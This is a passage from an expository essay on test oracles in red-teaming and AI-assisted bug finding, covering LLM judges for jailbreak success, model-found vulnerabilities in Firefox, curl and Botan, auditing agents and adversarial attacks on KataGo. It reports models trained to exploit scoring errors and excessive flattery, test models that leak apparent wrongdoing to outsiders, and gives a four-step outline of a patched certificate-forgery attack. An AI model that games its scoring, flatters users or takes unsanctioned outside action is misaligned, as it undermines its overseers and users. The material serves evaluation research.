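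Combining several judges gives limited protection. The same study tested each of its four judges on replies that the other three had got wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51 to 59 percent of replies overall, but on only 17 to 30 percent of these. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy should have stayed about the same. Like the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the judges tend to make mistakes in the same places.

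### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Let *α* be the true share of harmful replies, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags. On average, the measured success rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

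In their example, both systems give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The values of *t* and *f* below follow from the figures they give:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful replies (*α*) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies flagged (*t*) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies flagged (*f*) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

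System B looks much less safe only because the judge is quicker to flag its replies. More test prompts wouldn't help, since they would only measure 46 and 60 percent more precisely. If the tester knows *t* and *f* for each system, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 50 percent, and the result for system B is the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a tester needs human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates for this correction. Those examples have to include replies the judge did not flag, because *t* depends on how many failures the judge misses.

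Success rates can also measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. The first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

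The test requests can also be flawed. One benchmark of supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the benchmark's ten requests about political activities. A judge may correctly detect that a model answered the other requests and still count harmless behaviour as a failure.

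These problems also affect the tools that companies use. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, an open-source scanner that runs a library of attacks on a model and reports how many succeed. Most of its built-in evaluators follow fixed rules, such as searching for keywords. The researchers used both the built-in evaluators and a language model to judge the same set of about 23,000 replies.

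In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two methods disagreed on more than 5 percent of the replies. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one of these, "Misleading", on 97 percent. Both methods judged the same replies, so the differences came entirely from the evaluators.

Erez and colleagues used a second language model as a verifier to decide whether the built-in evaluators or the first language model was right. Across the 22 unstable categories, the verifier agreed with the built-in evaluators 72 percent of the time and with the first language model 89 percent of the time. These figures may favour the first language model, because two language models can share mistakes. The verifier agreed with a person on 93 percent of 200 replies, with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. The built-in rules did better than the first language model in 4 of the 22 categories, so replacing every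 rule with a judge model would make some results worse.

### When judges agree with people

Other studies find that judges can be quite reliable when their instructions specify exactly what to look for. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies, 730 in total, using the same general language model for the five that needed one. JADES did best, matching the human labels on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second.

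The second set contained no refusals, so it included harder cases. Only 73 of its 330 replies were successful attacks, so an evaluator that flagged nothing would have been right 78 percent of the time. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, was 85.5 percent accurate on this set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were not successful attacks.

Mu suggests that evaluators do better when they break the decision into smaller questions. The results for JADES and StrongREJECT fit that, but JailbreakRadar, which also has three explicit criteria, did considerably worse than either. The choice of criteria seems to matter as well as their number. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which its developers created, but it did best on the second set too.

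This result is compatible with the test by Wu and colleagues, in which JADES counted 79 percent of deliberately false answers as successes. The human labels in Mu's data mostly reflect whether a reply answers the request, which JADES measures much better than whether the answer is true.

Agreement with people also needs a fair standard, because people disagree with each other. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

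kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 86 percent of replies and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.86 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50), or 0.72. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, gave six people and a judge model the same written rubric. Each person decided whether 30 replies broke a particular rule. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 among the people, so replacing the judge with another person would have gained little on this task.

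*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) found lower agreement between three judges and two human raters on 50 replies to messages about subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence. The criteria included whether the reply refused the request and whether it was psychologically well founded. The best judge had an overall kappa of 0.57 with one rater and 0.61 with the other. The researchers used this judge to compare models, but didn't claim that it was as reliable as a person.

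A better judge model won't settle cases where people disagree, because judge models are measured against human labels. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) wanted more people to check automated verdicts, but the study found no common standards for choosing those people or telling them what to count as harm.

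## Can a language model recognise failures that no detector was built for?

A judge model with a written rubric checks only for the failures in the rubric. But a language model has learned from manuals, standards and source code what many kinds of system are meant to do, so it may recognise a failure that nobody listed. For example, if a sorting routine turns 3, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a model that has learned what "sort" means can report the missing 3 even if nobody gave it a length check.

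Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data transfer program curl, describes several sources of such knowledge in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). AI tools can detect when code doesn't do what the comment above it says. They can also use the rules of network protocols and the correct ways to call third-party libraries. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a login function. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, recognises that the function should admit only authorised users, even if the code lets others in.

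In most of the published work, the model flags code as possibly faulty and a different oracle decides whether it is, so the number of bugs found mainly measures how well the model searches. Only finds that the other oracle could not have confirmed can show whether the model can recognise new kinds of failure.

### A search limited to what a sanitizer can confirm

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model a virtual machine with the source code, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using these tools. They concentrated on memory corruption because a crash or a report from AddressSanitizer (ASan) can confirm it fairly easily. A logic error produces neither, because the program keeps working.

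The team wanted to avoid sending invented bugs to volunteer developers, who already receive many. It therefore designed the process to reduce false alarms:

1. The model looks for a fault and builds an input that triggers it.
2. A crash or an ASan report confirms the fault.
3. The model criticises the remaining finds, removes duplicates and ranks them.
4. A person validates each vulnerability before the team reports it.

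A logic error would have failed at step 2 even if the model had understood it. The 500 vulnerabilities are therefore little evidence of whether the model can recognise logic errors.

The GhostScript and CGIF examples do show a different way of searching. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, without success. It then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it found that the code assumed compressed data is always smaller than the original. GIF's compression method keeps a table of limited size and writes an extra "clear" code when the table fills up. With the right input, these codes make the output larger than the original, and it overflows the memory set aside for it.

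Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could execute every line and branch of CGIF and still miss this bug. But once an input causes the overflow, a sanitizer can report it. The model made the search more likely to trigger the fault, but an existing oracle still flagged it.

The same method worked on the Firefox browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* how Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files. Their 112 reports led to 22 recognised vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. They found that the model works best with a "task verifier", a trusted check of whether it has reached its goal, because it can then keep trying until it succeeds.

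According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 bugs were real, and tools such as ASan separate real bugs from hallucinations "perfectly". That claim is about false alarms, but ASan also misses some real bugs, such as an overflow from one field of a structure into the next. A search that discards whatever ASan doesn't confirm will discard that overflow too. Real bugs also aren't always dangerous, and Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test cases proved irrelevant to security.

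### 271 bugs in Firefox

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes Mozilla's earlier audits, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and listed possible vulnerabilities. The results were promising, but there were too many false alarms to do this on a large scale. An engineer may need hours to disprove a plausible report that a model wrote in moments.

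Mozilla's later system makes the model write and run a test case, and drops the report if the test doesn't reproduce the problem. Mozilla built this on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, first with Opus 4.6 and then with Mythos Preview.

Requiring a crash or sanitizer report with every flagged function removes false alarms but can also discard real errors. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 14 contain a memory error and 6 a logic error. A model flags all 20, along with 2 percent of the sound functions. That makes about 200 false alarms, so only 9 percent of the reports are real. The requirement removes nearly all the false alarms and keeps the 14 memory errors, but it also removes the 6 logic errors, which the model had recognised.

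Mozilla's requirement is slightly looser, since a test case can demonstrate something other than a crash. With Mythos Preview, the system found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It assigns a high rating based on predictable crash symptoms, such as an ASan report of a use of freed memory, and generally doesn't build an attack to see how serious a bug is. Instead, it assumes that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. This saves time and makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug, but it makes the rating depend on symptoms that ASan can report.

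### Bugs that fuzzers never reached and bugs they could not recognise

Many of the most impressive finds by language models are bugs that fuzzers had never triggered.

FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, had contained one such vulnerability for 16 years. The decoder numbers the slices that make up each frame, starting from 0, and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. In this table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". This causes no trouble in ordinary video, which has only a handful of slices per frame. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats the empty space beside the picture as part of that slice, writes outside its memory and crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that every earlier fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the bug. Any crash oracle could have flagged it if a fuzzer had produced such a frame.

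Most of the twelve sample bug reports Mozilla published also describe memory errors that are very hard to trigger. One error requires an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows and an unusual setting. Another requires thousands of certificate hashes to slow down a copying loop so that a second operation can interfere with it.

The clearest exception concerns which inputs to trust. Firefox displays websites in restricted processes, so that an attacker who takes over one still can't control the rest of the browser. According to the report, such a process could send any image to the privileged parent process as wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. If the image decoder had a flaw, the attacker could use it to escape the restricted process.

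A fuzzer could run this code all day without reporting a failure, because the parent process receives a picture and decodes it correctly. The failure is that it accepts the picture from a process it should not trust, and an oracle would need to know the browser's security design to flag that. Mozilla describes this reasoning as difficult to automate. The danger also depended on a second flaw that nobody had demonstrated, so even a perfect test case could not have shown a complete attack.

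This is good evidence that a model can flag a failure that crash oracles can't detect. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Mozilla chose the twelve reports somewhat arbitrarily and hasn't sorted all 271 bugs this way.

### How to confirm a logic error

Carlini and colleagues define a logic error as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. They report that Mythos Preview found many, including some that let an attacker log in without a password or a second factor and others that let an unauthenticated user become an administrator. The model also found that the Linux kernel deliberately gives ordinary programs one of its own memory addresses, the sort of leak that Pipe-Cleaner's rules are meant to detect. They concede that they cannot validate logic errors as reliably as memory errors, which they can validate almost perfectly. Most of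 the bugs had no fix at the time, so they published few details.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* fully describes one logic error and its confirmation, and credits the discovery to Claude without naming the version. The error was in Botan, a library that programs use to set up encrypted connections. A program connecting to a website has to check that the site's certificate leads back to an authority it trusts. Botan had a function to look up whether a certificate was in its store of trusted ones, but the function checked only for a certificate with the same name and identifier, which anyone can copy.

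An attacker could exploit the error in four steps:

1. Choose any trusted authority and copy its name and identifier into a new certificate.
2. Add the address of the website to impersonate.
3. Sign the certificate with a freshly made key.
4. Intercept a connection and present the certificate.

Botan would treat the forgery as the trusted authority itself and check its signature against the forgery's own key instead of the real authority's, so the signature would match.

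ASan would not have detected this failure, because every memory access was legal. Three runs confirmed it instead. Botan accepted a forged certificate with a copied name, while OpenSSL rejected the same certificate. Botan rejected a second forgery with an unrelated name, which showed that the copied name made the difference. A researcher at Anthropic repeated the test on the latest version and personally vouched for the report. Botan's developers released a fix ten days later.

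The comparison with OpenSSL is a derived oracle, made for a single bug that the model had already noticed. A differential fuzzer that ran both libraries might have found the bug without a language model, but only if its generator had copied the name of a trusted authority into a forged certificate. In this case, the model supplied both the forged certificate and the reason to compare the libraries.

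The verdict was also easy to accept, because nobody thinks that copying a name should be enough to impersonate a bank. It is just as clear that a program should not let someone log in without a password. For logic errors like these, a demonstration can be almost as convincing as a crash. Verdicts are harder to accept when people could disagree about what the program should do.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find. On 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94.2 percent, to be real. That share includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the developers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they lie in code that attackers can't normally reach. Developers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them. This number is low partly because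 patches take time, so it doesn't measure how many reports were wrong.

The dashboard also gives the type of bug for findings that are now public. It lists about 95 CVE records, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Roughly 70 are for memory errors or other faults that crash or stall a program. About 10 are for types of bug that testers have built detectors for or readily could, such as path traversal and command injection. The remaining 15 or so, which crash oracles and standard sanitizers would not flag, are mostly for errors in authentication, permissions or cryptography, including several ways to forge a signature or certificate.

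Logic errors are therefore a real part of what the models find. Their share of the public records doesn't measure the models' ability, though, because Anthropic chose to look mainly for memory errors and the list leaves out bugs whose details are still secret. The 94.2 percent figure also doesn't show how many logic errors the models missed, because the firms reviewed only what a model had flagged. Red-teaming labels have the same gap when only flagged replies are labelled.

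### What counted as a find in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The competing systems had to work without human help. The *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a crash reachable through one of the supplied test drivers. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit an input that reliably reproduced the crash.

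The crash didn't have to come from a sanitizer, but many types of flaw crash a program only when a sanitizer detects them. A command injection could count because a detector such as Jazzer's stops the program when it happens, but a wrong answer couldn't count if the program kept running.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects. To see how much the AI contributed, the researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeating this three times.

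| Language | Planted flaws | Found by the ordinary fuzzer | Found only by the competing systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The 22 extra finds are probably due mainly to language models, since nearly all the systems also used ordinary fuzzing and few improved it in other ways. For 15 of the 22, the system was given a recent code change and had to find the flaw that the change introduced or exposed. Other flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or one that would still trigger the fault after the program decompressed it. A model could work out what such an input should look like. Each find then had to pass the same test, a reproducible crash.

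The choice of sanitizer also affected the results. One planted flaw was a signed arithmetic overflow, which UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports but ASan doesn't. Only one of the seven systems handled it.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. As with the planted flaws, these earned points only if they produced a crash.

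One part of the contest came closer to testing a model's own judgement. The systems received 13 reports of possible flaws, 8 correct and 5 wrong, and had to identify the correct ones. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's opinion classified 10 and 9 reports correctly, while calling every report correct would have scored 8. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the systems, and newer models might do better, but the result gives little support for trusting a model's opinion alone.

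Repairs also lacked a reliable oracle. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the planted flaws to repair, along with inputs that triggered them, and tested it in two set-ups. An automatic check accepted a repair if the program compiled, no longer crashed on the input, and passed its functional tests. Two people then read each accepted repair and rejected 20 of 53 from one set-up and 26 of 57 from the other.

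Some of the rejected repairs stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of iterations, without fixing the cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The tests didn't check those colours, so the repair passed the automatic oracle.

### Why curl closed its bug bounty

The curl project had no reliable oracle for the vulnerability reports it received, so its developers had to investigate each one. The project used to pay for these reports, and during 2025 and early 2026 people sent in a growing number of worthless ones written with AI, which took almost no effort to write. Stenberg explains in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that this led the project to shut down the payment scheme on 1 February 2026.

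In March, curl went back to taking such reports through HackerOne, and their quality was much better. Nearly all still showed signs of AI, but 15 to 16 percent now described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same as in 2024 or slightly higher. More of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems. Reports arrived at about twice the rate of 2025, so the developers had more work than before, even though less of it was wasted.

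In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

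These three mistakes matter because knowledge of the intended behaviour is supposed to be the model's advantage. The model found places where curl might do something a user wouldn't expect, but the developers had already documented them. As with the file access that a sanitizer reported in elfutils, only somebody familiar with the software could tell whether the behaviour was a failure.

Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate. Curl is also an unusually hard target, because years of fuzzing and earlier AI scans had already removed most of the easy bugs. Those scans had led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. The scan with Mythos Preview found no memory errors, so ASan could not confirm any of the five findings. It also reported about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false alarms among them.

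Stenberg adds in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools have found new examples of familiar mistakes in curl but have not yet reported a new kind of vulnerability. A reader's comment on *High-Quality Chaos* quotes a similar view from Mozilla, that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. Crash oracles could not flag the forged certificate in Botan, but it too involved a well-known type of error, failing to check a certificate properly.

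### Checks that a model writes

A model can also write an oracle instead of acting as one. It then has to be right only once, and a fuzzer can apply the oracle to millions of runs with little added computation. Developers can read the oracle before relying on it, which they can't do with a model's private reasoning.

The main risk is that the model derives the expected result from the faulty code. Suppose it reads the sorting routine and writes a test for the list 3, 1, 3, 2. If it follows the code line by line, it will expect 1, 2, 3, and the faulty routine will pass. If it relies on the meaning of "sort", it will expect 1, 2, 3, 3, and the test will correctly fail.

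*Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) found, using 24 open-source Java projects, that language models, like older test generators, tend to write checks that match what the code does rather than what it should do. The models did better when tests and variables had meaningful names, which suggests that they infer the code's purpose partly from those names. Their checks were still more likely to detect faults than those of EvoSuite, an established test generator that records a program's current behaviour.

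A check that compares several runs avoids part of this problem, because the model doesn't have to predict any single output. But the model can still propose a false relation. For the table of staff in which Cho's salary is missing, it might suggest that the people who earn more than 4,000 and the people who don't together make up the whole table. Cho belongs to neither group, so a fuzzer using this plausible relation would report a bug in every correct database.

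Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs*, dealt with this by requiring a proof. Their tool, Argus, works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes two query patterns that should always return the same rows, with gaps for details such as column names.
2. A separate program tries to prove that the two patterns are equivalent, and the tool keeps only the pairs for which it succeeds.
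3. The tool fills the gaps with many pieces of SQL and compares the results on a real database system.

Argus found 40 previously unknown bugs in five heavily tested systems, 35 of them logic bugs. This is stronger evidence that a model can contribute to an oracle than most bug hunts provide, because the model proposed the relations that exposed the wrong results. But the second step, proving those relations, requires a precise definition of what an SQL query means. A web shop's refund policy rarely has such a definition. Requiring a proof also excludes valid relations that the proving program can't handle.

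### Auditing agents and their lists of concerns

For AI systems, researchers have also tried to generate the oracle along with the attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first wrote a varied set of goals for an attacker and a grading rule for each. The researchers then trained an attacking model, rewarding it when the target's reply met the rule for the current goal and when the attack differed from its earlier ones.

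Having a rule for each goal was more flexible than the single classifier for offensive language that Perez and colleagues had used, since a goal about medical advice could have its own rule. But the system still had rules only for failures that appeared among its goals. If the target gave a polite, harmful answer to a different question along the way, the rule for the current goal would not count it as a failure.

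Auditing agents leave more of the investigation to the model. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, takes short plain-language instructions, such as to test whether the target model will deceive a user under pressure. An auditor model creates a scenario, plays the user, and simulates the results of any tools the target tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model reads the whole transcript and scores it on a written list of concerns, including deception, flattery and attempts to gain power.

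A list of this kind covers much more than a classifier for one type of harm, and users can add to it. It can also contain broad entries, such as whether the transcript needs a researcher's attention, which let the judge flag something that nobody named. But a score on such an entry doesn't identify what went wrong, so somebody has to read the transcript, and people can read only a small share of transcripts.

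Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models with 111 instructions. In some of the invented workplaces, the model being tested discovered apparent wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders. Some models did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Whistleblowing was already a known concern, but strangely, the models reacted more to the story's tone than to any actual harm. The researchers learned this by designing further tests around the behaviour.

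In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well open-ended audits work. They gave target models hidden habits, such as excessive flattery, and had other models look for them. An agent that held many varied conversations with the targets found 7 of 10 habits. A second agent investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers. Working alone, it identified the cause in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42 percent.

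The auditors did not have a detector for each habit, so these results suggest they have some ability to recognise a failure from general knowledge. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had planted each habit and could tell whether an agent's answer was right. When an agent reports an unfamiliar habit in an ordinary model, there is no known answer to check the report against. A tester would have to confirm the habit by writing a test for it and repeating that test on other models, much as Anthropic's researcher did with the forged certificate.

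## Can search find a class of failure before anyone has built an oracle for it?

A short argument suggests that it can't:

1. A search reports a run only if its oracle flags the run.
2. An oracle flags a run only if the run meets the oracle's criterion.
3. No failure in class C meets the criterion.
4. Therefore, the search reports no failure in class C.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the search reported a failure in C, the oracle must have flagged it, so the failure must have met the criterion, which contradicts premise 3. The argument doesn't depend on the number of runs, so a longer search makes no difference.

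The conclusion applies only to what a search reports, and people can learn about a failure in other ways. Premise 3 is also stronger than the claim that nobody has built an oracle for C, because an oracle built for another purpose may cover C too.

### What the argument leaves open

A search can produce a failure and then discard it, as a fuzzer with a crash oracle does with the sorting routine that drops duplicates. About 70 percent of the runs in that example gave a wrong output. If a tester picked five runs at random and compared the inputs with the outputs, the chance of seeing at least one lost item would be

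1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%

The tester would almost certainly find the fault with just an idea of what sorting means, but only because the failure is so common.

Premise 3 can also be false for a class that nobody has described. It requires every failure in the class to fall outside the criterion, but failures with the same cause can have different symptoms. Suppose another program uses the faulty sorting routine on a list of four items and then reads the fourth item of the result. If the routine has dropped a duplicate, the result has only three items, and ASan will report a read past the end. A developer who investigates will find the forgotten case, even though ASan has no rule about sorting.

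It is fairly easy to say which runs meet the criterion with a crash oracle, but much harder with a trained classifier. If "criterion" means the written definition of harm, premise 2 is false, because classifiers also flag replies that don't fit the definition. If it means whatever the classifier flags, premise 2 is true by definition, but nobody can check premise 3 in advance. The same difficulty applies to a language model that looks for bugs using its general knowledge.

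The strict argument therefore doesn't settle whether search can help people discover a new class of failure. That depends on how much the criterion covers and on whether anyone looks at the runs it doesn't flag.

### A weakness found by trying to win

The best example of a search exposing a weakness that no one had described comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

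KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. They gave this attacker no description of any weakness to look for. Its goal was simply to win, and it learned in four steps:

1. Start with a randomly initialised network and let it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
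2. When the attacker looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the attacker only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo look further ahead.

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training the attacker took only 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed, as though the game were settled, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained to use, the stray stones meant KataGo got no points for that territory. Human players normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, so many would probably not call this a real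 defeat.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. When the researchers repeated the search, it produced an attacker with a completely different strategy.

The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without look-ahead. It also won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

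A high win rate against KataGo could simply mean that the attacker is a better player. Wang and colleagues therefore also had people play against the attacker, and amateurs beat it. Since KataGo easily beats amateurs, the attacker must be exploiting a weakness specific to KataGo.

People then had to work out what that was. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned the strategy well enough to use it without a computer. Playing online, the expert won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a decisive advantage. Other players later used the method against several other Go programs.

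The search had flagged only lost games, and people identified the ring as their common cause. Nobody had known to look for rings. Although KataGo had been public since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either weakness. The new class was defined by its cause, and its symptom was losing, one of the oldest criteria in the game.

KataGo's own training is also a kind of search with the same criterion, since the program plays against itself and learns from who wins, but it had not corrected the weakness. The oracle had been available all along. Wang and colleagues changed the generator by training an opponent specifically against KataGo, which improved the chance of reaching the fault, one of the three factors behind a report.

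Other general criteria have worked the same way. Ormandy's rule that fences must not change a program's result led to the discovery of Zenbleed, although the rule contains nothing about the faulty instruction.

### New defences, new attacks

Once KataGo's developers knew about the ring, they could train KataGo against it. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of its practice games in positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

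Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using later versions of KataGo and defences of their own. The table also includes the earlier results. Win rates in different rows are hard to compare because KataGo looks further ahead in some than in others, which makes it harder to beat.

| Version of KataGo | Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
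|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | Ring, after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | Ring, after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Also practice on positions from the two attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
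| Researchers' own | The same | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The researchers also replaced KataGo's neural network with another type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks still beat it. They suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play, because the program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself.

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that move. KataGo had trained with this rule and received information about which moves the rule forbids. The search again had no description of the mistake. The search used only 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's training, but the attack worked less well than the ring attacks when KataGo looked further ahead.

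Tseng and colleagues wanted to encourage a different strategy, so they started the gift attacker from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. The separately trained attacker in the last row began from the same early version and still learned to use a ring. Most of the reliable attacks in their study were variations on the ring. The search rewards whatever wins, so it tends to return to the easiest known weakness, and another weakness may go unnoticed until somebody blocks the first. The ring, for example, appeared only after Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early.

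People find the variations of the attack very similar and easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each variation it trained on without learning the general idea. So even a description of the weakness that people find obvious didn't lead to a reliable fix, at least in the versions tested up to 2024.

Go suits this kind of search unusually well. Its rules determine the winner of every game, a computer can check the result with very little computation, and a loss by such a strong program to such a weak one is plainly a failure. A chatbot conversation has no final score, and although a criterion as broad as "the user was worse off afterwards" would cover many unknown causes of failure, no program can apply it as reliably as the rules of Go.

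### Looking at outputs before choosing an oracle

If no general criterion is available, testers can look at what a system does and then build an oracle from what they see. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for language models. It objects that most automated red teaming, including the work by Perez and colleagues, begins with a ready-made classifier. It argues that if developers can already recognise a failure easily, they can filter it out of the training data or the model's replies, so finding more examples adds little. This is somewhat too strong, since a filter misses some failures and doesn't explain why the model fails. But a search is worth more if it can find failures that existing filters let through.

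Their method has three stages:

1. Explore: collect many outputs from the model and choose a varied sample.
2. Establish: have people label the sample, then train a classifier on the labels.
3. Exploit: train another model to write prompts whose replies the classifier flags.

The first stage gets its variety from clustering. A program represents each output as a list of numbers, groups outputs with similar numbers, and samples equally from every group. If testers want 20,000 outputs from 100 groups, they take 200 from each. A random sample of 20,000 would include only about 20 outputs from a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the total, so clustering gives people ten times as many chances to notice something odd in that group. This works only if the unusual outputs form a group of their own.

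Casper and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) to look for obviously false statements. They asked the model for interesting facts, using openings such as "A weird fact:", and paid people to label 20,000 of the resulting statements, two to each statement.

The researchers planned to label each statement as true or false by common knowledge. When they looked at the outputs, many fitted neither label, including opinions such as "Rainforests are amazing places" and obscure claims, so they added a third label, "neither". In the final data, 60 percent of the statements counted as true, 22 percent as false and 18 percent as neither. The two labellers chose the same label for 60.5 percent of the statements, and for 11.7 percent one chose "true" and the other "false".

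For comparison, the team trained a second classifier on CREAK, an existing collection of statements labelled true or false. They then ran the search with each classifier:

| Classifier | Replies flagged as false before the search | After the search | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-3's labelled statements | 30% | 74% | Prompts and replies about American politics, many of them apparently misinformation |
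| Trained on CREAK | 61% | 95% | Offensive or violent text that was mostly neither true nor false |

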